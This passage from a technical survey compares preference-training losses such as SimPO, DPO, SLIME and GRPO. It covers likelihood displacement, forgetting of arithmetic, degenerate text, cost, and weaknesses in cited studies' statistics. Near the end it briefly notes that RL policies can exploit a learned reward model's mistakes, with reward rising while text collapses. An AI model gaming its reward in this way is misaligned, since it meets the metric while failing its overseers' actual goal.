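where C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. DPO follows the same formulas with summed log-probabilities. The product g_w·g_l is large when a change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. Take ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 3 and C = 1. If the product is 0.5, the chosen average rises by 0.5 and the rejected one falls by 2.5. If it is 1.5, the chosen average falls by 0.5 and the rejected one by 1.5. The gap widens in both cases.

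When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on TL;DR summaries with SimPO, the average likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers both fell. The chosen answers became more likely under CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which have an imitation term. Dividing by length gives SimPO some protection against such falls when the two answers differ greatly in length, because the longer answer would otherwise tend to have a much larger gradient.

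A chosen answer can also lose probability because the model overestimates its chance of winning. According to the analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO training step raises an answer's probability only while its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies. An answer that wins 70% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the model gives it a 90% chance of winning.

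### Near-identical pairs

Pairs of mathematical solutions often differ in very few tokens. Meng and colleagues give the example of 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5, and suggest such pairs are one reason preference training can hurt arithmetic.

Yuan and colleagues worked out what one DPO step does to a chosen answer that differs from the rejected one in a single token. Before that token the two texts are identical, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. At the differing token, the correct choice gains probability. After it, both answers continue with the same words, and the step pushes their probability up after the correct token and down after the wrong one. These words are probably slightly less likely after the error, and the push on a token is stronger when its probability is lower. The downward push is therefore stronger, and because the two contexts are so similar, it also lowers the probability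 of those words in the correct answer.

They checked this on GPT-2 small by training it with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more likely only when it was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". When both answers also ended with the word "sentiment", the chosen answer became less likely, and its likelihood dropped further when the shared ending was longer.

When the correct and wrong solutions differ in length, SimPO's upward and downward pushes on a shared opening don't cancel. With β = 2 and a weight of 0.8, each token of a 60-token correct solution receives an upward push of 1.6/60, or 0.027, while each token of a 40-token wrong solution receives a downward push of 0.040. The net push on correct first steps that appear in both solutions is therefore downward, though it would be upward if the wrong solution were longer.

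Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, tried to avoid the problem by adding pairs that begin where the error begins. The correct steps before the error become part of the prompt, so the SimPO loss excludes them. Qwen2-7B-Instruct started at 81.7% on GSM8K and reached 82.1% with ordinary SimPO and 83.4% with MDPO. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it started at 54.2% and reached 54.9% with SimPO and 56.5% with MDPO. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so SimPO's gain there is about five problems. MDPO also used extra problems and corrections from GPT-4, so its larger gain may not come only from where the pairs begin.

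Besides similar wording, similar internal representations of the two answers can make the chosen answer less likely. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, selected by how similar the model's representations of the two answers were. The more similar the representations, the more the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, and in the least similar groups it rose. The number of differing tokens did not predict the fall, but this is weak evidence about mathematics, because UltraFeedback's answers come from different models and seldom differ by a single token.

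The same team found displacement even with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst case, while "Yes" became much more likely. Yuan and colleagues' theory predicts no fall for one-word answers, but it assumes that only the model's last layer changes.

The consequences can be serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B. The experiments did not include SimPO, but the same mechanism should operate there when both answers in a pair are the same length, because SimPO's gradient then points in the same direction as DPO's.

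### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, designed a loss without a reference model that controls the level of both answers as well as the gap. With their settings it is

L_SLIME = −0.1 · ℓ_w + 0.1 · avg[softplus(−log p_t − 1.25)^2.5] + max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(2.5 · (1 − Δ)),

where ℓ_w is the chosen answer's average log-probability, p_t is the probability of a token in the rejected answer, Δ is the gap between the two averages, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of max(0, z).

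The first part is an imitation term. The second part keeps rejected tokens from becoming extremely unlikely. This is meant to stop the model from unlearning the correct grammar and sound argument that a rejected answer usually contains plenty of. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.14 for a token with a probability of 50% and 21 for one with a probability of 1%. The third part widens the gap but stops at 1.5 nats per token, whereas SimPO's push weakens without stopping.

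The team ran SFT on a third of UltraFeedback and preference training on the rest, using LoRA. The table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10 and Arena-Hard win rates against the chat version of Gemma3-4B.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 / 7.5 | 5.40 / 32.1 | 4.71 / 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.15 / 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 |
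| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7 | 5.93 / 39.8 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME beat SimPO in all six comparisons and beat DPO in five. SimPO fell below the SFT model in three of them, and on Gemma3-4B it lost almost every Arena-Hard comparison. Afanasyev and Iov attribute this to unlearning, but they infer it from the scores and show no log-probabilities.

The SimPO baseline may also have been badly tuned. The paper gives γ = 0.2 but no β. If the team kept TRL's default of 0.1, the target gap was 2 nats per token, several times the values that worked for Meng and colleagues. All three losses used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷.

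When parts of SLIME were removed one at a time on Gemma3-4B, only the imitation term clearly mattered. Removing it lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing any other part left the score between 5.74 and 5.90. Changing the exponent from 2.5 to other values between 1 and 3 had a similar effect to removing one of those other parts, with scores from 5.66 to 5.86 and no clear trend, so the smaller drops may be partly noise.

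### Forgetting and the learning rate

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama-3-8B models, users reported that the models had become worse at arithmetic and general knowledge. The team then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates, and later did the same with Gemma-2-9B. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts contained no solved examples.

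| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| with SimPO | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| with SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| with SimPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | – | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| with SimPO | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| with SimPO | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
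| with SimPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, Llama kept about two thirds of the gain in chat and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling the rate added 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the GSM8K score by another 19.6. No run used a rate between these two, so it isn't clear whether the GSM8K score falls gradually or suddenly as the rate increases.

"Forgetting" may be too strong a word for the MMLU result. On a version of the test that shows five solved examples before each question, the same released model scored 66.5%, compared with 67.1% before SimPO. The model had apparently kept most of its knowledge but become worse at using it without examples. Its GSM8K score fell by 13 points even with examples, so the evidence for a loss in arithmetic is stronger.

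Gemma hardly changed on either test. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two model families but don't identify it. The learning rate can't explain the contrast by itself, since 10⁻⁶ harmed Llama and not Gemma. The prompt source and scoring model were also the same. The remaining possible causes are the models themselves, the answers they wrote for their own training pairs, and any differences in other settings. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore harm another.

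### TruthfulQA and GSM8K across methods

The original comparison of losses shows a similar contrast between tests. Each cell below gives the TruthfulQA score, then the GSM8K score, in per cent, with the older preference labels.

| Training | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.4 / 28.1 | 66.8 / 40.5 | 45.3 / 46.3 | 51.7 / 68.7 |
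| SimPO | 50.7 / 22.2 | 68.4 / 35.3 | 59.5 / 31.5 | 60.7 / 50.7 |
| DPO | 53.1 / 21.8 | 66.7 / 40.3 | 53.5 / 38.7 | 59.0 / 49.8 |
| KTO | 56.6 / 38.5 | 68.5 / 38.8 | 55.8 / 39.0 | 58.2 / 57.0 |
| ORPO | 47.9 / 42.2 | 66.3 / 36.9 | 56.1 / 50.0 | 54.4 / 64.6 |

SimPO raised TruthfulQA scores in all four settings, by 1.6 to 14.1 points, and its scores on both Llama models were the highest of any loss function. It lowered GSM8K scores in all four settings, by 5.2 to 18.0 points. DPO lowered GSM8K scores about as much as SimPO in two settings and clearly less in the other two, so keeping a reference model only sometimes reduced the drop.

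Meng and colleagues suggest that scores on TruthfulQA rise because UltraFeedback contains examples that reward truthfulness. The form of the test may also matter. This version of TruthfulQA scores only the probabilities the model gives to supplied true and false statements, and SimPO trains much the same skill. GSM8K requires the model to write a whole solution, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Meng and colleagues list the training data, the settings, a mismatch in prompt format and falling likelihoods as possible causes of the losses on GSM8K, but don't separate the effects of each.

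### Repetition, word salad and ignored instructions

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained models for longer than usual to see how their text breaks down. The standard run covers about three quarters of one pass through the SimPO training data, and the long run is three times as long. In the table, "degenerate" means repetitive or nearly empty, and the last column shows how often a separate reward model ranked the trained model's text above the starting model's.

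| Starting model | Length of SimPO run | Degenerate samples | Preferred to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, pre-trained | standard | 0.7% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B, pre-trained | long | 80% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained | standard | 30% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained | long | 86% | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | standard | 1.3% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | long | 0% | 34% |

The last two rows are closest to normal practice because they use the SFT model and main settings of Meng and colleagues. About three quarters of a pass over the data improved the text, while a little over two passes made it worse than before. None of the text was repetitive, but counting repeated phrases does not catch failures like the one in the standard Llama-2 run, where the samples had turned into strings of unrelated words.

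Li and colleagues trace the repetitive kind of collapse to the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model's last layer computes token probabilities. Training shifts the hidden state by nearly the same amount at every position, in both chosen and rejected answers. In four collapsing runs with related losses, this shift lowered both answers' average log-probabilities by 15 to 65 nats per token, but typically changed the gap between them by less than 3. Because the loss depends on that gap, it does little to prevent the shift. If the shift favors one token strongly enough, the model writes that token over and over. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

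How far a loss keeps widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters more here than whether it has a reference model. By Li and colleagues' measure, SimPO with β = 2.5 and γ = 1 practically stops widening the gap at 2.4 nats per token, and DPO with β = 0.1 does so at about 0.3. SimPO's loss without the margin and with β = 0.12, which is close to TRL's default, keeps widening it until 42. In a standard run, this version made 99% of Llama-2-7B's samples degenerate, and adding a reference model made no difference.

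Small models are also vulnerable to this kind of loss. In a version that ranks four answers about driving decisions, again mostly with β = 0.12, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed within the standard training length for that dataset. TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters collapsed by six times that length. Llama-3.2-3B did not, and Gemma-2-2B had not collapsed at three times the standard length, so the outcome doesn't depend on size alone.

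In milder cases of damage, a model may fail to follow instructions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio-7B to score learners' speech in a fixed format in *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*. They found that SimPO alone sometimes made the model depart from the prompt, but they don't say how often. Their set-up had two known risks, a β of 0.1 and pairs that differed only in a few scores. They added an imitation term with a weight of 0.1, but even then SimPO barely changed the model's agreement with human raters.

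### Warning signs in the log

The most useful curve is the chosen answers' average log-probability on held-out pairs. In SimPO runs, training software often logs this value, multiplied by β, as the chosen reward. It is negative from the start, so a fall shows only in comparison with its value at the first step. DPO's chosen reward starts at zero, so a negative value means the chosen answers have become less likely. A moderate fall is common in successful runs, and none of these studies gives a threshold at which it becomes dangerous.

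A reward gap that keeps growing after reward accuracy has levelled off is another bad sign. In Li and colleagues' runs, accuracy levelled off within 300 to 500 steps, and the untreated runs with the largest gaps typically collapsed. Reward accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. Across 17 Llama-2-7B runs with various losses, models that ranked held-out answers more accurately tended to write worse text (rank correlation −0.78).

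Other damage appears only in the text the model generates. Repetition is easy to count, and measuring how improbable the text is under the starting model helps detect unrelated words. In the Llama-3-8B runs after SFT, this measure was 1.35 nats per token in the standard run and 3.86 in the long one. Forgetting is not clearly visible in preference-training logs, so finding it requires running a test such as GSM8K at several checkpoints.

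### Remedies and the sizes at which they were tested

| Remedy | Up to about 3 billion parameters | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Pythia 1B | Llama-3-8B |
| Fewer passes through the data | decline over five epochs at 135 million parameters | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B |
| Imitation term added to the loss | Gemma-2B, with DPO only | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-Audio-7B |
| SLIME | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B |
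| Removing pairs with similar answers | Gemma-2B, with DPO only | Llama-3-8B, with DPO only |
| Pairs that begin at the error | – | Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B |

Lowering the learning rate is the best-supported change, since it helped SimPO at both 1 and 8 billion parameters. For a closely related loss, Li and colleagues found that collapse depended on the learning rate summed over all steps, so the length of training mattered too. From two earlier runs, they predicted that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it had collapsed by step 250. Halving the rate may therefore help little if the number of passes over the data is doubled. Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three passes in preliminary runs and found that one generally worked best for every loss.

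The earlier test on Llama-3-8B showed that the imitation term protects arithmetic but lowers chat quality. The term also doesn't remove the underlying shift in probability. In a long Llama-2-7B run with Li and colleagues' ranking loss, it kept degenerate samples down to 2%, but a single token still gained 71% of the probability lost by the rejected answers' tokens.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an imitation term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusals more than the imitation term did. This filter needs only one pass of the model over the data, so it suits small budgets, but it discards most of the dataset.

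None of these studies tests early stopping directly. The short and long runs suggest it would help, but a long run stopped early differs from a run planned to be short, because its learning rate is still high when training stops.

### How much of a difference is chance

Few of these experiments repeat SimPO training with different random seeds. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations for AlpacaEval 2, but these describe uncertainty in evaluating one trained model, not how much the score would change if the model were retrained. Afanasyev and Iov fixed the seed at zero for every run, and Li and colleagues used one seed for each SimPO setting.

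The IFEval comparison by Xu and colleagues is an exception because it averaged over five seeds. Lin's results give a rough idea of the noise. Two runs that trained Qwen2-7B on whole solutions with a SimPO-type loss scored 82.1% and 82.5% on GSM8K, a difference as large as the first run's gain over the starting model. The 20-point fall on GSM8K at the higher learning rate is far too large to be evaluation noise, but without repeated runs nobody can say how often that setting would cause it.

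## SimPO against reinforcement learning from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO only with other offline losses. In a footnote, they noted that many studies had compared PPO with DPO, and left the comparison of PPO with SimPO to future work. Few people have made that comparison since. Most of the direct evidence comes from one study of arithmetic, so this section also relies on studies that compare reinforcement learning with DPO and similar losses.

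RLHF uses a learned reward model, and the policy can exploit that model's mistakes. For arithmetic, reinforcement learning can instead use a program that checks the final answer. Style and length don't affect this reward, but a policy can still raise it by learning the answer format the program requires.

A comparison of SimPO with RLHF is weak evidence of how SimPO compares with reinforcement learning that uses a program to check answers. SimPO and RLHF both learn from preferences, so comparing them tests two ways of using similar information. A program that checks answers also provides information that general preference data lack, namely which answers are correct. An offline loss gets much the same information if its pairs consist of right and wrong solutions. The main remaining difference is then that reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers as the policy changes.

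### Arithmetic training at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest test that includes both SimPO and reinforcement learning. Li wrote OXRL, a software framework in which 51 training methods share the same code for loading models, feeding data and evaluating results. The study used about 240 training runs, and its main part compares eight methods on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

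All the training data come from GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. SFT used the dataset's solutions, while the preference losses used pairs that the models generated. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and made three passes through its data. The batch settings imply only about 150 updates per run. Li trained all the weights of the models with up to 3 billion parameters and used LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter model.

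The three reinforcement learning methods are versions of GRPO that sample four answers to each problem. SGRPO computes its loss token by token, whereas GSPO and CISPO work at the sentence level. Li set the KL penalty to zero, so these runs, like SimPO, did not penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. Omitting the penalty is less risky here than in the Pythia runs described earlier, where the policy could exploit a learned reward model.

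The table shows the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model solved.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
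| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

At 0.5 billion parameters, SimPO gained 6.5 points over the starting model, less than half as much as any other preference loss. SGRPO did better than SimPO but slightly worse than the other offline methods. At 1.5 billion, SGRPO scored highest, 3.6 points ahead of SFT, 8.9 ahead of DPO and 19.3 ahead of SimPO.

Li suggests that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solves enough problems for reinforcement learning to improve it. This is plausible because of how GRPO computes advantages. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. At the starting models' success rates, four independent attempts would all fail about 42% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters and 22% at 1.5 billion. The real shares are probably higher, because all four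 attempts at a hard problem tend to fail.

The version of GRPO mattered as much as the choice between online and offline training. GSPO scored about the same as SimPO at 1.5 billion parameters, though that result comes from a checkpoint after the first pass, and clearly worse at 0.5 billion. CISPO left both models almost unable to answer correctly. Clipping cut off 73% to 85% of its updates, and its KL divergence became undefined. The evidence that reinforcement learning beats SimPO at these sizes therefore applies only to SGRPO.

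At 3 billion parameters, SimPO fell below the starting model, and every method scored far lower than at 1.5 billion. At 7 billion, the ranking of the offline methods completely reversed. SimPO had the highest score, 85.8%, and SFT barely improved on the starting model. Li attributes the reversal to model size.

### Twenty losses at 1.5 billion parameters

In a second experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times each with DPO and 19 other preference losses, then compared each of the 19 with DPO. Because that many comparisons can produce apparent differences by chance, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026 (0.05/19). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2% against 49.8%.

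Li concludes that changing the loss function changes scores by only about 1 point and that people can safely use ordinary DPO. The experiment is too small to support that figure. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points more than DPO, but even that difference missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.013), so the test cannot show that the differences are only about 1 point. Li also states that five runs per loss give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, which is hard to reconcile with the ORPO result.

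Li's p-values may also overstate the evidence, because they assume independent runs. Li reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs, which suggests that those runs were copies of each other. Identical models would give identical answers under the greedy decoding that Li used, since it always picks the most probable token. Yet in the reported results, accuracy varies between runs for every loss function, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points.

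SimPO's deficit is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and the missing reference model does not seem to be the cause. ORPO and CPO also lack one, but they scored 53.9% and 51.4%. Both have an imitation term, and plain SFT also did well at this size. SimPO and AlphaPO (41.7%), which have neither a reference model nor an imitation term, scored lowest. This fits the earlier evidence that imitation protects arithmetic ability, but the settings may also have disadvantaged these two losses.

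### Tests outside GSM8K

The differences almost vanished when Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on other tasks. On the 5,000 problems of MATH, SFT scored 27.0%, SimPO 26.7%, KTO and SGRPO 26.6%, and DPO 26.5%. These scores don't justify ranking the methods on MATH, because the whole range is 0.54 points, or 27 problems, and the sampling error of a single score is about 0.6 points. Li nevertheless describes them as another change of ranking, with SimPO rising from last to second.

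Li also averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The starting model scored 59.3%, and the trained models ranged from 59.0% (SimPO) to 59.5% (SGRPO). At 7 billion parameters, the starting model scored 68.9%, and the trained models ranged from 68.4% (SimPO) to 69.1% (IPO). SimPO scored lowest both times, but the margins were too small to matter.

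These near-ties are encouraging in that none of the methods caused noticeable forgetting on the multiple-choice tests. They also make it doubtful that a 19-point lead on GSM8K reflects much better reasoning. Training on GSM8K can teach a model both to solve similar problems and to format its solutions as the test expects. Learning that format may not help on MATH, which has its own answer format, or on the multiple-choice tests, where the model only assigns probabilities to supplied text.

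### Does the ranking reverse with size?

Li found that SimPO is worst in small models and best at 7 billion parameters. This would matter to anyone choosing a method for a small model, but several features of the experiment weaken the finding.

SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which set a target gap of 5 nats per token. Li writes that the 20-loss experiment used each method's published defaults. SimPO's values are the defaults in TRL, but Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Other published examples stay close to those ranges. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, uses β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5, which gives a target gap of 0.2 nats per token.

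With Li's settings, widening a pair's gap from 0 to 1 nat per token lowers the loss only from 0.97 to 0.91. Li's plot for the 0.5-billion-parameter model shows a flat validation loss for SimPO, as one would expect from these numbers. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was also the highest that Meng and colleagues tried, and SimPO over-optimised at that rate on Pythia 1B.

Poor settings can't explain the reversal by themselves, because Li used the same β, γ and learning rate at every size. But the low scores show only that this configuration trains small Qwen models badly, not how SimPO would have done with a β of 2 or more.

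The scoring rule had a larger effect on the reversal. Li's main results use strict matching, in which the standard test software accepts only a number that follows a fixed marker. The software can also extract answers flexibly, by taking the last number in the output. The table gives both scores, in per cent, from the original runs.

| Model | Scoring | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | strict | 54.7 | 51.2 | 43.4 |
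| 1.5B | flexible | 55.6 | 49.8 | 43.1 |
| 3B | strict | 18.0 | 16.5 | 6.9 |
| 3B | flexible | 44.3 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | strict | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 7B | flexible | 80.3 | 85.0 | 81.0 |

With flexible scoring, SimPO trails DPO at all three sizes. At 7 billion parameters, it drops from first place to fourth of five, behind DPO, IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%). The 4-point gap to DPO is close to what Gorbatovski and colleagues found on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B after tuning each loss.

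Li interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign that training without a reference model teaches a model to format its answers well. But a strict score can exceed a flexible one only if some outputs contain the right number after the marker and then a different number later. The net difference was about 64 of the 1,319 problems. The 7-billion-parameter SimPO model may therefore have kept writing after it finished its solution, a flaw that strict matching ignores.

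The 3-billion-parameter results mostly reflect format. The starting model solved 62.9% of the problems under flexible scoring but only 10.7% under strict scoring. All three training methods lowered the flexible score, by 19 to 22 points, while SFT and DPO raised the strict one. GSM8K's own solutions contain the marker, so SFT teaches the format directly. SimPO trails DPO by 9.6 points under strict scoring but only 2.4 under flexible scoring. Li's evidence that size matters more than anything else includes the jump in the starting models' scores from 10.7% at 3 billion parameters to 75.8% at 7 billion, but much of that jump is also due to format.

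At 1.5 billion parameters, the two scoring rules give SimPO nearly the same score, so format does not explain its weakness there. Li does not report a flexible score for SGRPO, so it is unclear how much of SGRPO's lead comes from better arithmetic.

A bug affected the repeated runs. PyTorch's tool for dividing data among processors shuffles the data with a seed of zero by default, and Li's framework did not pass it each run's seed. As a result, the offline runs used the same data in the same order. DPO scored exactly 51.18% at 1.5 billion parameters with each of three seeds. Li later found and fixed the bug, then reran five methods at that size.

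| Training, 1.5B | Original score | Scores with three working seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 |

SimPO's deficit grew in the repeated runs, making it the study's best-supported finding about SimPO. The original SimPO score was higher than all three new ones, so a single run's score can be off by several points, which matters for the other sizes. At 3 billion parameters, DPO scored 16.5% and 12.4% with its two working seeds. Li writes that SimPO stays below the starting model at this size regardless of seed, but reports only one SimPO score for full training.

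Li reports no corrected runs at 0.5 or 7 billion parameters. SimPO's first place at 7 billion therefore depends on what amounts to one run each of SimPO and DPO, in which SimPO led by 2.0 points, or 26 problems. Sampling error alone is about 1 point for each score. The standard deviations of 0.0 printed beside both results are due to the fault.

The switch from full training to LoRA at 7 billion parameters could have caused the reversal, so Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA. The SFT and DPO scores changed by less than 2 points, and SimPO scored 6.90% with both methods. LoRA may still matter at 7 billion parameters, where Li couldn't make the same comparison because the hardware couldn't train all the model's weights.

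With LoRA on one GPU, the same methods took 12 to 13 minutes to train at 3 billion parameters and about 330 to 360 minutes at 7 billion. Training took more than 25 times as long for a model a little over twice as large, which size alone should not explain. Slower memory handling could account for part of the gap, but so could a longer run on more data. If the 7-billion-parameter models received more training, the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of size.

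### What reinforcement learning costs

Reinforcement learning takes longer because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training, one token at a time. An offline method only computes the probabilities of existing text, which a GPU can do for all tokens at once. Li also needed a second GPU for each reinforcement learning run, so he left these methods out at 3 and 7 billion parameters. Whether SimPO could compete with SGRPO at those sizes is therefore unknown.

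The table compares costs at 1.5 billion parameters on H100 GPUs. The gain is the number of points above the starting model on GSM8K.

| Training | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours | Gain | GPU-minutes per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 14 | 0.23 | 23.2 | 0.6 |
| DPO | 1 | 20 | 0.33 | 17.9 | 1.1 |
| SimPO | 1 | 14 | 0.23 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| SGRPO | 2 | 84 | 2.8 | 26.8 | 6.3 |

One SGRPO run used as much GPU time as 12 SimPO runs. SimPO was as fast as SFT but gained only a third as much, so it gained the least for its GPU time of the three offline methods. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO took 183 minutes on two GPUs and SimPO took 4 minutes on one, so SGRPO used about 90 times as much GPU time. SGRPO took longer on the smaller model, which is odd, and the two runs may have differed in length.

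Li's figures do not include generating the preference pairs. The starting model had to write the answers in those pairs, so the true ratio is probably lower. However, the same pairs can be reused for many runs, whereas reinforcement learning needs new answers for each run.

Training models of this size costs little with either method. At Li's price of about $3 per GPU-hour, the SGRPO run cost roughly $8 and the SimPO run 70 cents. The whole study took about 235 GPU-hours, or $705. Trying a dozen combinations of β, γ and learning rate for SimPO costs about as much as one SGRPO run, though SGRPO has settings to tune as well. Cost is a weak reason to rule out reinforcement learning at 1.5 billion parameters if the task is checkable and a second GPU is available.

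At 7 billion parameters, one SimPO run took 5.5 GPU-hours and one DPO run took 6.0. Li recommends SimPO with LoRA at this size because it takes the least compute per point gained. This recommendation depends on strict scoring, since DPO scored 4 points higher than SimPO under flexible scoring and took half a GPU-hour more.

### Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model

No published study appears to have been designed to compare SimPO with RLHF below 3 billion parameters. Çağatan and Akgün come closest, since they ran both offline SimPO and online training on Pythia 1B, but they were testing whether an entropy bonus can replace a KL penalty. The remaining evidence comes from comparisons of PPO, GRPO and related methods with DPO.

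Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about DPO and PPO. As Raheja and Pochhi summarise them, Xu, Fu and colleagues found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that carefully tuned PPO was better, while Ivison, Wang and colleagues found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that DPO could match it with high-quality preference data. In the second study, better data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by only 2.5%. Neither result transfers directly to SimPO, but the second suggests that a small advantage for one method can easily disappear when the data change.

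In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, testing 17 methods by their count on a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, in more than 3,500 runs. The tasks were TL;DR summarization and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Each method had the same compute budget, with three values for each of three settings, chosen after discussions with the methods' inventors.

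The training reward came from another 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A separate test on TL;DR instead used a formula that combined word overlap with a length penalty. In the final evaluation, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent for the best-known methods.

| Method | TL;DR | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
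|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Imitating the best of several answers | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

DPO did as well as the simpler forms of reinforcement learning and about 10 points better than PPO. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 3 points, so GRPO's lead on TL;DR could be due to chance, but PPO's deficit probably isn't. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge picks the better answer only 70% of the time, which adds uncertainty.

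This DPO was an online version that collected new preferences during training, so its good result does not show that a fixed set of preference pairs is enough. If anything, the similar scores of DPO, REINFORCE and GRPO suggest that the loss matters less when all methods learn from newly generated answers. SimPO was not among the 17 methods. SLiC, which uses the same loss as SLiC-HF, did no better than the SFT model on summaries.

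Spangher and colleagues also found that training with a reward model became harder when both the policy and the reward model were small. In some runs, the reward rose while the policy collapsed into repeating itself, and one model answered a prompt with "increa" over and over. The best runs mostly used the lowest learning rate tested, 10⁻⁷, and a weak tie to the SFT model. They suggest that a model needs either small updates or a strong tie to its starting point, and that imposing both may hold it back. SimPO has no such tie, so it relies entirely on small updates.

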